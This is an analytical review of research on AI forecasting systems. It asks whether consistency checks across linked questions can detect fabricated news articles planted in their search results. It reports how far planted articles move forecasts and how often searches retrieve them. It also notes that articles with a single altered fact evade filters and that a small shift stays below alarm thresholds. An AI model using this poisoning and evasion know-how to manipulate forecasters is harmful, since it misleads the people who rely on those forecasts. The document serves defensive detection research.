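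Small changes in wording have large effects on some models. Andrews and Sarkar added irrelevant remarks to the stock questions, and some of these made GPT-OSS-120B's answers about ten times less coherent. One of the most damaging was a note that the user knew little about forecasting but had a gut feeling of around 70%. This was probably because the number pulled the answers for both an event and its complement towards 70%, although they can't both be that high. Dragonevskiy asked a small model about factual statements, using yes-or-no questions in Russian and true-or-false questions in English. For 13% of the statements, the two probabilities differed by more than 50 points.

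A forecasting system can also make inconsistencies worse after the model has answered. The AIA Forecaster's final correction moves probabilities away from 50%. It treats an event and its negation symmetrically, so probabilities that sum to 100% still do afterward, but it can push other sums further from 100%. When Yuan and colleagues applied the correction to their forecasts, the squared error on negation pairs rose by 61%.

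Some failures occur because the questions were badly written and the logical links between them aren't exact. Yuan and colleagues had a language model screen their linked questions, then read 50 approved sets of each type and found no errors. This gives 95% confidence that fewer than 5.8% of the approved sets of any one type were flawed. Bad questions are therefore unlikely to explain most of the contradictions in their data, but an error rate of a few per cent would still matter for a detector.

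Asking the questions separately also adds to the incoherence. When Andrews and Sarkar put all 14 stock questions to GPT-OSS-120B in a single request, its incoherence fell to about the level that rounding alone would cause. A detector can't rely on this remedy, because a model that sees the whole set may make its answers agree even when one of them depends on a false report.

People also make incoherent probability judgments, and Andrews and Sarkar describe this as well documented. But they did not ask people their stock questions, and Paleka and colleagues compared only language models, so we can't tell from either study whether a 58% failure rate is worse than a human forecaster's.

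### Do inconsistent forecasters make worse forecasts?

If inconsistent forecasters also tended to be inaccurate, a failed check would be useful even when nobody had manipulated the forecasts. Paleka and colleagues tested for this link by comparing each forecaster's average violation with its Brier score. A correlation near 1 would mean that the more inconsistent forecasters were also less accurate.

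Violations of the conditional check tracked forecasting error most closely, with a correlation of 0.92 on the platform questions and 0.71 on the news questions. The negation check was unreliable, with a correlation of 0.60 on the platform questions but −0.36 on the news questions, where forecasters with larger negation errors tended to be slightly more accurate. This may be because a forecaster who always answers 50% passes the negation check but not the conditional check. The total violation across all ten checks had a correlation of 0.62 on the platform questions and 0.49 on the news questions.

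Paleka and colleagues warn that they tested only a limited selection of forecasters, and that better models may be better at both accuracy and consistency. To see how much general ability could explain, they compared Brier scores with error rates on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam. The correlations were 0.55 on the platform questions and 0.38 on the news questions, so the conditional check correlated more strongly with accuracy than the exam did. They left out forecasters with Brier scores worse than 0.25 because including them would have made the relationship look stronger.

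Andrews and Sarkar found a similar pattern across their fifteen models. The rank correlation between incoherence and Brier score was 0.91, although some of the models may have learned the actual stock returns during training. Both studies compare one forecaster with another, so they don't show that a forecaster's contradictory answers are less accurate than its other answers. A detector would need that evidence to judge a particular forecast.

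### Can training reduce the contradictions?

Training a model to forecast accurately has mixed effects on its consistency. *Scaling Open-Ended Reasoning to Predict the Future* (2025) describes OpenForecaster-8B, a version of Qwen3-8B trained with rewards for correct answers and accurate probabilities. On the long-range questions that Paleka and colleagues published, this training lowered the average violation from 0.031 to 0.026. The score on the "and" check improved most, from 0.016 to 0.004, but violations on the negation check rose from 0.043 to 0.063.

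Fixes aimed at one check have also failed to carry over reliably to others. Fluri and colleagues told GPT-4 to write out the opposite question and answer both together. Strong negation violations fell from 10.9% to 2.9%, but strong paraphrase violations rose from 12.5% to 17.3%. Paleka and colleagues used a program that generated linked questions, collected GPT-4o-mini's answers and replaced the original forecast with the price that a trader would set to remove the contradiction. The forecasts became more consistent on the rules that the program corrected, but they did not reliably improve on other rules or in accuracy.

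A more direct method is to penalise contradictions during training, as Andrews (2026) proposes in *Revealed Rationality*. Dragonevskiy trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model against a simulated trader that profited from its contradictions. The typical negation violation fell from 0.237 to 0.0015, and the model was about as accurate on held-out facts as one trained without the trader. Dragonevskiy also had to reward the model for correct probabilities. Without that reward, two of four runs became consistent at the expense of accuracy, in some cases by giving every statement a probability near 50%. Even with the reward, one of four runs on a 7-billion-parameter model lost most of its accuracy. These experiments used simple statements of fact, so the results may not carry over to forecasts that depend on a changing collection of news.

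Yuan and colleagues left their forecaster unchanged and trained a second model to reconcile its answers. The second model reads the forecaster's probabilities and reasoning for a set of linked questions, then revises each forecast. It reduced the squared error on negation pairs by 89% and improved the Brier score by 9.3%. When they trained it on the probabilities alone, it still removed most of the contradictions, but the Brier score improved by only 2.7%. They then asked GPT-5.1, with no extra training and without seeing the reasoning, to make each set satisfy the rules. It removed every contradiction but made the Brier score 4% worse.

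A reconciler is trained to remove contradictions, so it could lower the false-alarm rate, but it would probably also remove the contradictions caused by a planted article. A detector would have to check the separate answers before the reconciler revised them.

### How many alarms would be attacks?

Suppose a forecasting service answers 10,000 questions and attackers have planted articles for 1% of them. In the best case for a detector, all 100 attacked forecasts fail the negation check and raise alarms. If the service's clean forecasts fail as often as o1-mini's, 58% of the time, the other 9,900 raise 5,742 false alarms. Attacks then account for 100 of the 5,842 alarms, so an alarm raises the chance that a forecast was attacked from 1% to just 1.7%.

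The table repeats the calculation with other clean failure rates. In the GPT-OSS-120B rows, this rate is the share of the 100 stock-and-date combinations on which a trader could guarantee at least the stated profit.

| Model and test | Clean forecasts that fail | Alarms that are attacks |
|---|---|---|
| o1-mini, negation | 58% | 1.7% |
| o1-mini, consequence | 27% | 3.6% |
| GPT-4, negation gap above 20 points | 10.9% | 8.5% |
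| GPT-OSS-120B, profit of at least 0.1% | 48% | 2.1% |
| GPT-OSS-120B, profit of at least 0.5% | 15% | 6.3% |
| GPT-OSS-120B, profit of at least 1% | 6% | 14.4% |

In the best row, about one alarm in seven comes from an attack. That could be good enough if an alarm only led to a second look at the sources. But the row describes the most coherent of fifteen models, answering questions about stock returns with no news to read, and its 6% failure rate comes from only six failures. The averages from Yuan and colleagues don't give a failure rate for the table for a forecaster that searches. If 7% of pairs accounted for all the error, about 12% of alarms would come from attacks. If every pair were off by 22 points, every forecast would trigger an alarm, and 1% of alarms would come from attacks.

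If any single failure triggers an alarm, adding checks can increase the number of false alarms but never reduce it. At o1-mini's failure rates on the platform questions, 75% of clean forecasts would fail at least one of the negation and conditional checks if the failures were independent.

The share of questions attacked matters as much as the failure rate, and the 1% is only an assumption. If attackers targeted 10% of the questions in a heavily traded market, attacks would rise to 16% of alarms at o1-mini's failure rate on negation checks and to 65% at the 6% rate. If they targeted 1%, attacks would make up at least half of alarms only if no more than about 1% of clean forecasts failed. Badly written questions alone could push the failure rate above that. For each type of linked question, the upper limit from the audit by Yuan and colleagues is 5.8% badly written. If that many were, and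 all of them caused false alarms, even a perfectly coherent forecaster would produce about six false alarms for every attack.

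## How far does a planted article move a forecast, and does it reach the linked questions?

Two research teams have measured how planted articles change AI forecasts. In one study, a single false article moved forecasts by 13 percentage points on average. In the other, a single false article reversed most of the forecasts that had disagreed with it. Neither team measured whether the forecasts stayed logically consistent, so we have to infer the effect on linked questions from partial evidence.

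### How far do forecasts move?

Lu and Zhang used 500 resolved ForecastBench questions, 85% of which had resolved to no. Their forecasters searched 17.4 million English-language articles from Common Crawl News, a public archive of pages from thousands of news sites. To keep the outcomes hidden, forecasters could retrieve only articles archived in the 60 days before the forecast date. Lu and Zhang ignored the articles' printed dates, which ranged from 1995 to 2029.

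Lu and Zhang built three forecasters based on the design by Halawi and colleagues, using small open models with 7 or 8 billion parameters. Two ran on Qwen2.5-7B. One had ordinary instructions, and the other was told to give more weight to base rates and kept only the most relevant articles. The third ran on Hermes-3, which is from a different model family, to test whether articles written by one model would mislead another.

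For each question, a language model wrote articles supporting the answer the attacker wanted. A forecast flips if it crosses 50% toward that answer. Lu and Zhang also ran each clean forecaster twice to measure the noise floor, which is how much its answers differ between runs with no attack. As a second control, they gave the forecaster five neutral articles on each question's topic to measure how far extra documents alone would move a forecast. The table shows the results for the ordinary Qwen forecaster when the attacker wanted a yes.

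| Articles added | Average move | Forecasts that flipped |
|---|---|---|
| None, second clean run | 6 points in either direction | 12% |
| Five neutral | 4 points towards yes | 30% |
| One false | 13 points towards yes | 56% |
| Five false | 22 points towards yes | 74% |
| Ten false | 27 points towards yes | 89% |

Neutral articles also flipped 30% of forecasts, so the false claims can't account for the whole effect. After we subtract the effect of the neutral articles, five false articles moved forecasts by 18 points and raised the flip rate by 44 percentage points. We can't make the same correction for one false article, because Lu and Zhang added neutral articles only in groups of five.

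Lu and Zhang also tried an attacker who always pushed against the forecaster's clean answer. Five articles then flipped 69% of the ordinary Qwen forecaster's answers and 73% of the cautious one's. Caution made the forecaster easier to flip because the false articles scored higher for relevance than genuine news (5.8 versus 3.4 on a six-point scale), so a stricter filter removed mostly genuine articles. The same articles moved forecasts by about 21 points whether their labels named a major news agency or an obscure site.

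Zhang and Stadie tested five much stronger models from different companies, including GPT-5.6, Claude Sonnet 5 and Grok 4.20. They asked 183 questions about share prices and 308 from prediction markets and ForecastBench, on sports, politics and economic data. In the first part, they placed one fabricated article at the top of the five passages that the model read. Their main measure was reversal, the share of forecasts initially contrary to the planted article that changed to agree with it.

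The reversal rate was 82% on the stock questions and 74% on the prediction-market questions. Every model tested was vulnerable, with reversal rates from 75% to 97% on stocks. Sports forecasts were the hardest to reverse, at 51%, and political forecasts the easiest, at 88%. Some forecasts change sides by chance, especially when they start close to the dividing line. When a clean run was repeated, 17% of the opposed stock forecasts reversed. Among opposed prediction-market forecasts, 5% reversed when the search missed the planted article.

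Zhang and Stadie put a genuine article in the same position to separate the effect of the false claim from the effect of adding a document. The genuine article changed 22% of stock decisions (up, down or no clear call), while the fabricated one changed 64%. On the prediction-market questions, the figures were 17% and 52%. The fabricated article moved the typical stock forecast by 1 percentage point of return, compared with 0.2 for the genuine one.

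Flips and reversals count how many forecasts cross a threshold, so they don't measure how large a contradiction an attack would create. A move from 48% to 52% counts as a reversal and a move from 5% to 45% doesn't, although the second would cause a much larger violation if the linked answers stayed the same. The average shifts from Lu and Zhang are more useful, but they come from much weaker models.

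### Does the forecaster find the article?

In the second part of their experiment, Zhang and Stadie added the article to the news archive and let each system do its own searching. They rebuilt two deployed systems from published descriptions. The AIA Forecaster uses ten agents and a supervisor, and xAI's Grok system averages eight independent forecasts. They compared both with a forecaster that searches once, by both keyword and meaning, and reads five passages.

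| System and subject | Runs that retrieved the article | Reversal when forced to read it | Reversal with its own search |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single search, stocks | 17% | 80% | 33% |
| AIA Forecaster, stocks | 88% | 54% | 33% |
| Grok system, stocks | 90% | 93% | 41% |
| Single search, politics | 33% | 88% | 31% |
| AIA Forecaster, politics | 98% | 63% | 63% |
| Grok system, politics | 97% | 77% | 74% |

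The first two rows show the same final reversal rate, 33%, but for different reasons. The single-search forecaster rarely found the article, and most of its reversals were noise. In the full set of stock questions, 20% of its opposed forecasts reversed when it missed the article and 76% when it found the article. The AIA Forecaster nearly always found the article but gave it less weight, partly because each agent read about 22 passages instead of five.

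Reading more widely gives limited protection, because some models follow the planted article anyway. When Zhang and Stadie ran the AIA Forecaster on Grok 4.20, it reversed 96% of the stock forecasts that opposed the article. Four other single-search designs, which used different retrieval methods, found the article in only 2% to 4% of runs. The article competed with far fewer passages in the archives (about 2,900 to 4,500) than it would on the open web, so real systems might find it less often.

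Forecasts also moved more when a false article ranked higher in the search results. In Lu and Zhang's test with five false articles, forecasts moved by 26 points when one of the articles ranked first, by 8 points when the highest-ranked one was between seventh and twentieth, and by almost nothing when the search found none. The questions differed between these groups, so rank may not explain the entire difference.

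### Why do models follow a false report?

Language models can't reliably tell invented news from real news that they have never seen. Zhang and Stadie showed 975 passages, one at a time, to four models and asked whether each was fabricated. The models flagged 98% of the fabricated passages but also 46% of the genuine ones. Claude Sonnet 5 flagged 68% of the genuine passages, and GLM-5.3 Flash, which flagged the fewest, still flagged 20%.

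The models have some ability to spot the fabrication. When Zhang and Stadie told them that exactly one of five passages was false, they identified it in 94% of cases. In normal use, a forecaster isn't given the number of false articles, which may be zero.

The models also rarely questioned the false report. Another language model read their explanations and judged that 95% of single-search forecasts relied on the fabricated event, and that only 6% included any doubt that it had happened. In 29% of attacked runs, the AIA Forecaster's supervisor noted that the event had only one source or was missing from other coverage. But the supervisor's forecast replaces the agents' average only when its confidence is high, which happened in 10 of 300 runs.

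*What LLM Forecasters Know but Don't Say* tested a smaller forecasting model, EF-8B, by inserting one misleading article into the prompts for 489 questions. The model accepted the false evidence and cited it on 81.2% of the questions, mentioned the article but resisted it on 14.7%, and accepted it without mentioning it on only 2.5%. Here too, a user who read the explanations would usually see which article had changed the forecast, but would still have to check whether it was true.

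### Would the search for a linked question find it?

Each linked question gets its own search, so a false report can change a linked answer only if that search also finds the report and the model then works out what it implies for that question.

Nobody appears to have measured how often a planted article reaches linked questions. Zhang and Stadie measured exposure on the question each article targeted. They also prepared 24 stock questions about companies that no planted article mentioned, but don't appear to report the results. Those results could show whether false news spills over to unrelated companies, but not whether a false report of a tram drivers' strike vote affects the forecast for a strike by any public-transport workers.

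Their other results suggest that exposure can depend heavily on the question. Nineteen of the prediction-market questions asked whether a price would be above a given level on a certain date. Searches found the planted article in only 5% of runs on these questions, because the archive contained many genuine price reports that ranked above it. Across all the prediction-market questions, the single-search forecaster found it in 28% of runs. Once the article was in the text, it reversed 88% of opposed forecasts on the price questions, so these forecasts were protected only because searches rarely found it. Searches could also miss the article on a linked question if the press covers that question's subject heavily.

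A system that searches more widely is more likely to find a planted article. Zhang and Stadie say the deployed systems had high exposure because their agents approach a question from different angles. An agent asked about a strike by any public-transport workers would probably search for news about tram drivers too.

As a rough comparison, if a linked question had the same exposure as the targeted one and the two searches were independent, the single-search forecaster would miss the article on the linked question 83% of the time after finding it for the targeted one. The AIA Forecaster would miss it 12% of the time. The searches are probably not independent, because an article that ranks well for one question tends to rank well for a similar one. The true figures are therefore probably lower, but they could be higher if the linked question were about a different subject.

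In tests of EF-8B, removing a single genuine article from the prompt moved the forecast by more than 5 percentage points in 460 of 1,303 cases, although random variation between runs would explain some of these changes.

### Would the model apply the claim to the linked question?

Zhang and Stadie came closest to testing linked questions by using the same article on forecasts for two periods. They took 37 shares from ForecastBench and asked about each over 7 days and over 30 days. A single-search forecaster that had to read the planted article reversed 72% of the 7-day forecasts that the article opposed, but only 54% of the 30-day ones. For the Grok system, the reversal rate fell from 95% at 7 days to 39% at 30 days.

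This shows that one false report can have unequal effects on two related forecasts even when the model reads it both times. The forecasts need not contradict each other, because a share can fall this week and still end the month higher. A sensible forecaster might also expect bad news to matter less after a month. The two rates may cover different shares, since each counts only the forecasts that opposed the article in that period. Lu and Zhang similarly found that their attack was weakest on questions from Metaculus, which had longer horizons and more detailed resolution criteria.

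Another 53 of the stock questions could have provided a stricter test. They asked for the difference between two shares' returns, which must equal the difference between the separate forecasts for those shares if all three numbers are expected values. For example, forecasts of 3% and 1% imply a difference of 2 points. If a false report lowers only the first forecast, to −2%, the difference should become −3 points. Zhang and Stadie pooled these questions with the rest and report no comparison with separate forecasts for the two shares. They also report no consistency test for a further 42 questions, which asked for a share's return given some economic event.

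When false articles support opposite outcomes, the order in which a model reads them can change its forecast. Zhang and Stadie gave a model two fabricated reports about the chipmaker Texas Instruments, one about a large supply deal and one about an antitrust lawsuit. It predicted a five-day gain of 4% when the deal came first and a loss of 6.5% when the lawsuit came first. This example is extreme. Across 41 questions with two opposing articles, putting the attacker's preferred article first raised the share of forecasts that agreed with that article by only about 9 percentage points. Still, a model could retrieve the same pair of articles in different orders for two linked questions and give contradictory answers.

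Studies of knowledge editing offer more distant evidence. Knowledge editing changes a fact stored in a model's parameters, such as who runs a company. Answers that depend on that fact, such as the nationality of the company's head, should then change too. In *Evaluating the Ripple Effects of Knowledge Editing in Language Models*, Cohen, Biran and colleagues (2023) call these further changes ripple effects. They built a set of tests for them and found that the leading editing methods often failed to make the related answers consistent with the edit.

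Later researchers have tried to explain and fix these failures. *Why Does New Knowledge Create Messy Ripple Effects in LLMs?* (2024) relates them to a measure of how similar the model's training signals are for the edited fact and the related one. *Revisiting Ripple Effects in Knowledge Editing through Pressure-Aware Joint Neighborhood Optimization* (2026) also studies the problem and cites other recent work on predicting ripple effects and on using logical rules to carry an edit through to related facts.

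This research shows that a model can state a new fact without adjusting everything that follows from it. It doesn't measure how often that would happen with a planted article, which leaves the model's parameters unchanged. The article's claim can affect a forecast only if the forecaster reads the article, and a forecaster that does can reason from the claim directly.

### Would the answer to the negation move by the same amount?

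A model that applies a false report consistently should lower the probability of no strike by as much as it raises the probability of a strike. Khandoga, Kostiuk and colleagues (2026) came close to testing this in *Belief Propagation in LLM World Models*, using slanted but genuine news. They use "belief propagation" to mean the path from a text to a forecast, not from one forecast to another.

Four models predicted price changes in 111 prediction markets about the war in Ukraine, 65 of them on whether one side would control a particular place by a certain date. The models first saw little beyond price data, then repeated the task with English-language news, a war map, a price chart and traders' comments. On the territorial questions, the added material made three of the models more inclined to predict Russian gains. When it shifted their predictions in that direction, the shift was wrong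 64% to 72% of the time. The fourth model's shifts towards a Russian gain were wrong just as often, even though it had information about the outcomes from training data that postdated the markets' resolution.

Khandoga and colleagues also reversed the questions, asking whether Russia would fail to capture a place, and reversed the price data to match. Some answers contradicted the originals, mostly in one direction. For the model that had information about the outcomes, contradictions in that direction outnumbered those in the other by 47 to 1.

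They describe the common pattern as the original forecast going down and the reversed one going up. Taken literally, those changes are consistent, because a lower chance of capture means a higher chance of failure. They attribute the pattern to the news being stronger evidence against failure than for capture. That explanation makes sense only if "up" refers to the chance of capture implied by the reversed answer. The model would then have lowered both the chance of capture and the chance of failure, so the two would add up to less than 100%.

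Random error would normally produce contradictions in both directions, so a ratio of 47 to 1 suggests a systematic cause. The cause may be the slanted news, but it may also be the model's knowledge of the outcomes. Khandoga and colleagues don't report how many pairs contained contradictions, how large the contradictions were, or whether adding the news made them more common.

Lu and Zhang's results suggest another reason why the two answers might not move by the same amount. Their small models tended to raise their forecasts when they read more articles, whatever the articles said. The average forecast was 20% when the system kept no articles and 46% when it kept three to five. With the ordinary Qwen forecaster, five false articles supporting "yes" raised forecasts by 21.5 points, while five supporting "no" lowered them by only 9.7.

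Suppose those averages also applied to a question and its negation, and the forecaster found the false articles for both. The first answer would rise by 21.5 points and the second would fall by 9.7, so their sum would increase by about 12 points. Adding five neutral articles to each question would account for about 7 of those points. Lu and Zhang never asked the negated questions, so this is only an illustration, but it shows that false articles could affect both answers and still leave them contradicting each other, and that ordinary news could cause a similar contradiction.

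### The missing experiment

Zhang and Stadie planted articles, as did Lu and Zhang, but neither study tested whether the forecasts were coherent. Paleka and colleagues did test coherence, but on forecasts made without planted articles. Yuan and colleagues came closer to the necessary experiment, because their forecaster searched the web separately for each question in a linked set. They restricted the search by date and blocked prediction-market sites so that the forecaster couldn't look up the answers, but they didn't add any false articles.

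The missing experiment would combine the two approaches by asking a full set of linked questions with and without a planted article and recording which searches found the article. Researchers would also need to repeat the runs without the article, because Yuan and colleagues found a typical gap of about 22 points on negation pairs even when nobody had attacked the forecaster. That gap is larger than the average shift of 13 points from one false article in Lu and Zhang's study.

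### Should a detector examine articles or forecasts?

Zhang and Stadie argue that monitoring forecasts doesn't help, because average accuracy hardly changes under attack, and that detection has to work on the retrieved passages. On the stock questions, the single-search forecasters predicted the right direction 48% of the time without the planted article and 52% with it. Accuracy fell from 50% to 15% when the attacker's direction was wrong and rose from 46% to 86% when it was right. These changes cancelled out because the attacker's direction was correct in about half the cases.

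That is a good reason not to rely on average accuracy, but it doesn't rule out a consistency check. A violation score is never negative, so violations can't cancel out the way gains and losses in accuracy can. If a planted article changes one answer in a coherent negation pair by 30 points and leaves the other unchanged, the score rises regardless of the direction of the change or whether the new forecast turns out to be right.

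Lu and Zhang's results also show that the effect on average accuracy depends on the attacker's goal. When the false articles always opposed the cautious forecaster's clean answer, its Brier score worsened from 0.184 to 0.372. When they always supported "no", the forecasts still moved, but someone watching only the average score would have seen it improve slightly, to 0.177, because most of the questions resolved "no".

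One advantage of examining the passages is that Zhang and Stadie have tested it against planted articles. They used the forecasting model to check each passage and discard any it classified as fabricated. This removed 99.7% of the invented articles and cut the reversal rate on 100 of the stock questions from 74% to 23%, but it also discarded 34% of the genuine passages. On days without an attack, the filter changed 27% of the forecaster's decisions, compared with 18% when they simply reran the forecaster.

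The filter was much weaker against real articles with a single altered fact. It missed 65% of them, and they reversed 32% of opposed forecasts with or without the filter. A consistency check wouldn't depend on how genuine an article looked, so it might detect some of the changes the filter missed, but only if the altered article moved some of the linked answers and not others.

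## When does a planted article make the answers incoherent?

A planted article makes a forecaster's answers incoherent only if it changes some of them and the others don't change to match. If the forecaster applies the false report to every linked question, the answers fit together as well as they did before. Consistency checks therefore detect when a forecaster applies evidence to some linked questions but not others, whether the evidence is true or false.

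### Why shared false evidence leaves no contradiction

Suppose a forecaster has a single probability distribution, Pr, over everything that might happen, and then reads some evidence E. In the tram example, E could be the appearance of a news report that the drivers have voted to strike. The forecaster answers each question A with the conditional probability

F(A) = Pr(A and E) / Pr(E).

These answers obey the laws of probability. None is negative, and an event that is certain to happen gets Pr(E) / Pr(E) = 1. If A and B can't both happen, then Pr(A and E) + Pr(B and E) = Pr((A or B) and E), and dividing by Pr(E) gives F(A) + F(B) = F(A or B). The answers therefore come from a single distribution, and by de Finetti's theorem nobody can make a Dutch book against them.

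Answers to conditional questions are also consistent. The answer to "B if A" is Pr(A and B and E) / Pr(A and E). Multiplying it by F(A) gives F(A and B), as the conditional check requires.

The proof holds whether or not the drivers really voted. In the tram example, the clean probabilities were 4% for a strike and a resignation, 16% for a strike alone, 6% for a resignation alone and 74% for neither. Suppose the forecaster thinks such a report is 9⅓ times as likely to appear if a strike is coming as if one isn't. Multiplying the two strike probabilities by 9⅓ and rescaling all four to total 100% gives 14%, 56%, 2.25% and 27.75%. The chance of a strike is now 70% and the chance of no strike is 30%. The forecaster's only mistake was to trust the report too much, and the answers still satisfy every rule.

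The proof also implies that if a forecaster's answers contradict each other, either it used different evidence for different questions or its answers didn't come from one distribution in the first place. Language models' answers often don't come from one distribution, even without an attack. Yuan and colleagues describe contradictory forecasts as a special case of these systems' wider failure to maintain a coherent model of the world.

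### Uneven retrieval and uneven weighing

A forecaster may retrieve an article for one question and miss it for another, or it may read the article for both and give it more weight in one. *Improving Consistency in Retrieval-Augmented Systems with Group Similarity Rewards* (2025) separates these two causes of inconsistency in systems that answer several wordings of the same question. To test the search, it retrieves documents separately for each wording and measures how much the results overlap. To test the model, it supplies the same documents for every wording and compares the answers.

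The second measurement would work for linked forecasts, but overlap could be misleading because one document may matter more than all the others. Suppose two searches return five passages each and share four, but the fifth is the planted article in one search and a genuine article in the other. The overlap is 67% (four of six distinct passages), but the attack affects only one forecast. If the planted article is the only passage they share, the overlap is 11% (one of nine), and the attack affects both. Researchers would need to record whether each search found the planted article.

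A forecaster can also use genuine news in one answer and miss it in the other. Suppose the tram drivers really have voted to strike, but the search for the no-strike question doesn't find the report. The forecaster gives 70% to a strike and 80% to no strike, just as it would if the report were false and had reached only the first question. The violation score is the same in both cases, but when the report is true, the 70% is the better-informed answer.

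Genuine news can also mislead a forecaster. Lu and Zhang found that some forecasts made without a planted article were badly wrong because real coverage, including reports of an apology letter from Volodymyr Zelensky to Donald Trump, pointed to the wrong outcome. They suggest that the model treats anything on topic as strong evidence.

The size of a contradiction may not distinguish false news from real news either. In Zhang and Stadie's experiments, genuine articles changed about a third as many decisions as fabricated ones, but the genuine articles were recent stories that the search hadn't picked, while the fabricated ones supported a specific answer. A real report of a strike vote would support an answer just as strongly as an invented one, and should change the forecast just as much.

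### A forecast that rose from 15% to 95%

The Tether case shows how much coherence depends on the answer to the linked question. Five fabricated articles raised the forecast that the company would become insolvent in 2025 from 15% to 95%. Lu and Zhang didn't ask whether Tether would avoid insolvency, so the second column below is hypothetical. It starts at 85%, which is coherent with the clean forecast of 15%. The last two rows use the average shift of 13 points that Lu and Zhang measured for a single false article.

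| Insolvent | Not insolvent | Arbitrage metric |
|---|---|---|
| 15% | 85% | 0 |
| 95% | 85% | 1.08 |
| 95% | 45% | 0.27 |
| 95% | 15% | 0.030 |
| 95% | 5% | 0 |
| 28% | 85% | 0.026 |
| 28% | 72% | 0 |

If the answer to the negation stays at 85%, the score is 1.08, more than a hundred times the pass mark of 0.01. If that answer falls to 5%, the score is zero, even though the forecast of insolvency is just as wrong. A partial fall also lowers the score sharply. At 45%, halfway between the two, the score is three-quarters lower than at 85%. At 15%, the two answers still add up to 110%, but the score is less than half of o1-mini's clean average of 0.07 on the platform questions.

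The answer to the negated question would probably have changed a lot. The forecaster kept all five false articles in the Tether case, and across all the questions its searches found 84% of the articles planted for them. The negation's answer would stay at 85% only if the search for it missed all five. If each article independently had an 84% chance of being found, that would happen about once in 10,000 attempts. A contradiction would be much more likely to come from the forecaster weighing the articles differently for the question and its negation.

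A single article is easier to miss, but it moves the forecast less. If the forecast reaches 28%, the violation score is only 0.026, even if the forecast for the negated question doesn't move at all. The forecast would have to reach about 38% before the score matched o1-mini's average without manipulation. An attacker who needed only a small shift in a market price could keep the forecast well below that level.

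### Which checks would respond?

The table below compares four checks in the best case for a detector, in which the false articles change only the Tether forecast. The clean answers to the linked questions are invented:

- 20% that any company behind a dollar-pegged digital currency will become insolvent
- 60% that bitcoin will fall below $50,000 if Tether becomes insolvent, and therefore 9% for both
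- 10% that a large bank will fail if Tether becomes insolvent, and therefore 1.5% for both

The last column gives the average clean violations that Paleka and colleagues measured for o1-mini.

| Check | Forecast rises to 95% | Forecast rises to 28% | o1-mini, platform and news questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Negation | 1.08 | 0.026 | 0.07, 0.08 |
| Paraphrase | 1.08 | 0.026 | 0.07, 0.06 |
| Consequence, any such company | 0.91 | 0.009 | 0.03, 0.03 |
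| Conditional, bitcoin | 0.32 | 0.014 | 0.04, 0.07 |
| Conditional, bank | 0.037 | 0.002 | 0.04, 0.07 |

The smaller shift scores below o1-mini's clean average on every check. The larger shift stands out on every check except the conditional one about a bank.

#### Negation and paraphrase

The negation and paraphrase checks score highest when only one answer moves, but this is least likely to happen with negated and paraphrased questions. They use the same names and subject as the original question, so a forecaster will probably run similar searches and find the same article.

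Adding "not" to a question may do little to change the search results. Petcu, Bhargav and colleagues (2025), in *A Comprehensive Taxonomy of Negation for NLP and Neural Retrievers*, report that search models that match texts by meaning perform worse on queries containing negation. *Reproducing NevIR* (2025) re-examines a benchmark that tests for this problem by pairing two contrasting documents with two queries and checking whether a search model ranks the right document first for each. A model that ignores the "not" would return the insolvency stories for both Tether questions. Neither work tested forecasters, which usually write their own search queries. But a forecaster asked whether Tether will avoid insolvency would have little reason to leave insolvency out of its search.

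Lu and Zhang's small models tend to raise their forecasts whether the news they read is false or ordinary. When a model has read the article for both questions, the negation check can still detect this tendency, because it pushes the total of the two forecasts above 100%. The paraphrase check can't detect it, because both answers rise together.

#### Consequence

The consequence check would detect the false rise in the Tether forecast if the forecast for the wider question stayed at 20%, but it can't detect a false fall. In a real example of a false fall from Lu and Zhang, fabricated articles lowered the forecast probability that Denis Villeneuve's next film would be related to *Dune* from 95% to 15%, although the correct answer was yes.

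Suppose the forecaster had also given a 97% chance that his next film would be related to either *Dune* or James Bond, and the attack did not change that answer. The narrower event is now at 15% and the wider one at 97%, which is consistent, so the consequence check gives a score of zero. The negation check would give 1.08 if the answer to the negated question stayed at 5%, because the two probabilities would add up to only 20%. The consequence check also misses an attack that raises the wider event's probability without changing the narrower one's.

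#### Conjunctions and conditionals

Conjunctions and conditionals bring in a second subject, so their searches can more easily miss the planted article. In the bitcoin example, the clean answers are coherent because 15% times 60% is 9%. The attack raises the 15% to 95%, and 95% times 60% is 57%. If the forecaster still gives a 9% probability that both events happen, the conditional check scores 0.32. If that probability rises halfway, to 33%, the score is about 0.06, close to o1-mini's clean averages. If it rises to 57%, there is no contradiction.

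The conditional answer can stay at 60% whether or not the search finds the planted article, because the question already assumes that Tether becomes insolvent. The exception is an article that also contains news about what would happen next. The conjunction question matters most. A search for it might return mostly articles about the bitcoin price, and in Zhang and Stadie's price-level questions, genuine price reports usually outranked the planted article.

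The Tether forecast rises by 80 points, but the bank check scores only 0.037 because its low conditional probability reduces that rise to 8 points.

Joint questions can also be noisy. When Andrews and Sarkar added questions about two stocks' joint returns to separate questions about each stock, the guaranteed profit against GPT-OSS-120B rose by an average of 0.24 cents per dollar staked. That increase was larger than the model's entire score in the basic one-stock test, 0.21 cents. For o1-mini, the average violation was no higher on the conditional check than on the negation check, but an attack also produces a much smaller violation on the conditional check. In the bitcoin example, the conditional score is less than a third of the negation score.

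### Why better search weakens the signal

A forecaster with a better search is more likely to find the planted article, but also more likely to find it for every linked question. To see the effect on detection, suppose attackers target 1,000 questions, each with one linked question, and the two searches in each pair are independent and equally likely to find the article.

| Exposure on each question | Target search misses the article | Only the target search finds it | Both searches find it |
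|---|---|---|---|
| 17% | 830 | 141 | 29 |
| 50% | 500 | 250 | 250 |
| 90% | 100 | 90 | 810 |

The 17% and 90% figures are close to those Zhang and Stadie measured for the single-search forecaster and the deployed systems, respectively. At 17% exposure, most attacks don't reach the target question, and most of those that do miss the linked question. At 90%, only one in ten of the attacks that reach the target misses the linked question, and the number that reach both rises from 29 to 810.

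Asking more questions would help if the searches were independent, but real searches are unlikely to be. With four linked questions and independent searches that each had a 90% chance of finding the planted article, at least one search would miss it 34% of the time.

Zhang and Stadie's experiments with extra articles show how strong this dependence can be. The search found a single planted article in 21% of runs. Planting eight reworded articles raised exposure to only 28%, when it would have reached 85% if each had an independent 21% chance of being found. Four versions that approached the same invented event from different angles raised exposure from 25% to 59%, much closer to the 68% that independence would give.

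Those experiments varied the article while the question stayed the same, so they don't test linked questions directly. They do suggest that similar wording leads to similar results, and that a change of angle makes the results more independent. A negated question probably behaves like a reworded copy, while a question about how Tether's insolvency would affect banks might behave more like a new angle. The amount of competing news also matters. Exposure for the single-search forecaster ranged from 7% to 29% across four periods, and in a quiet week the planted article could reach every linked question.

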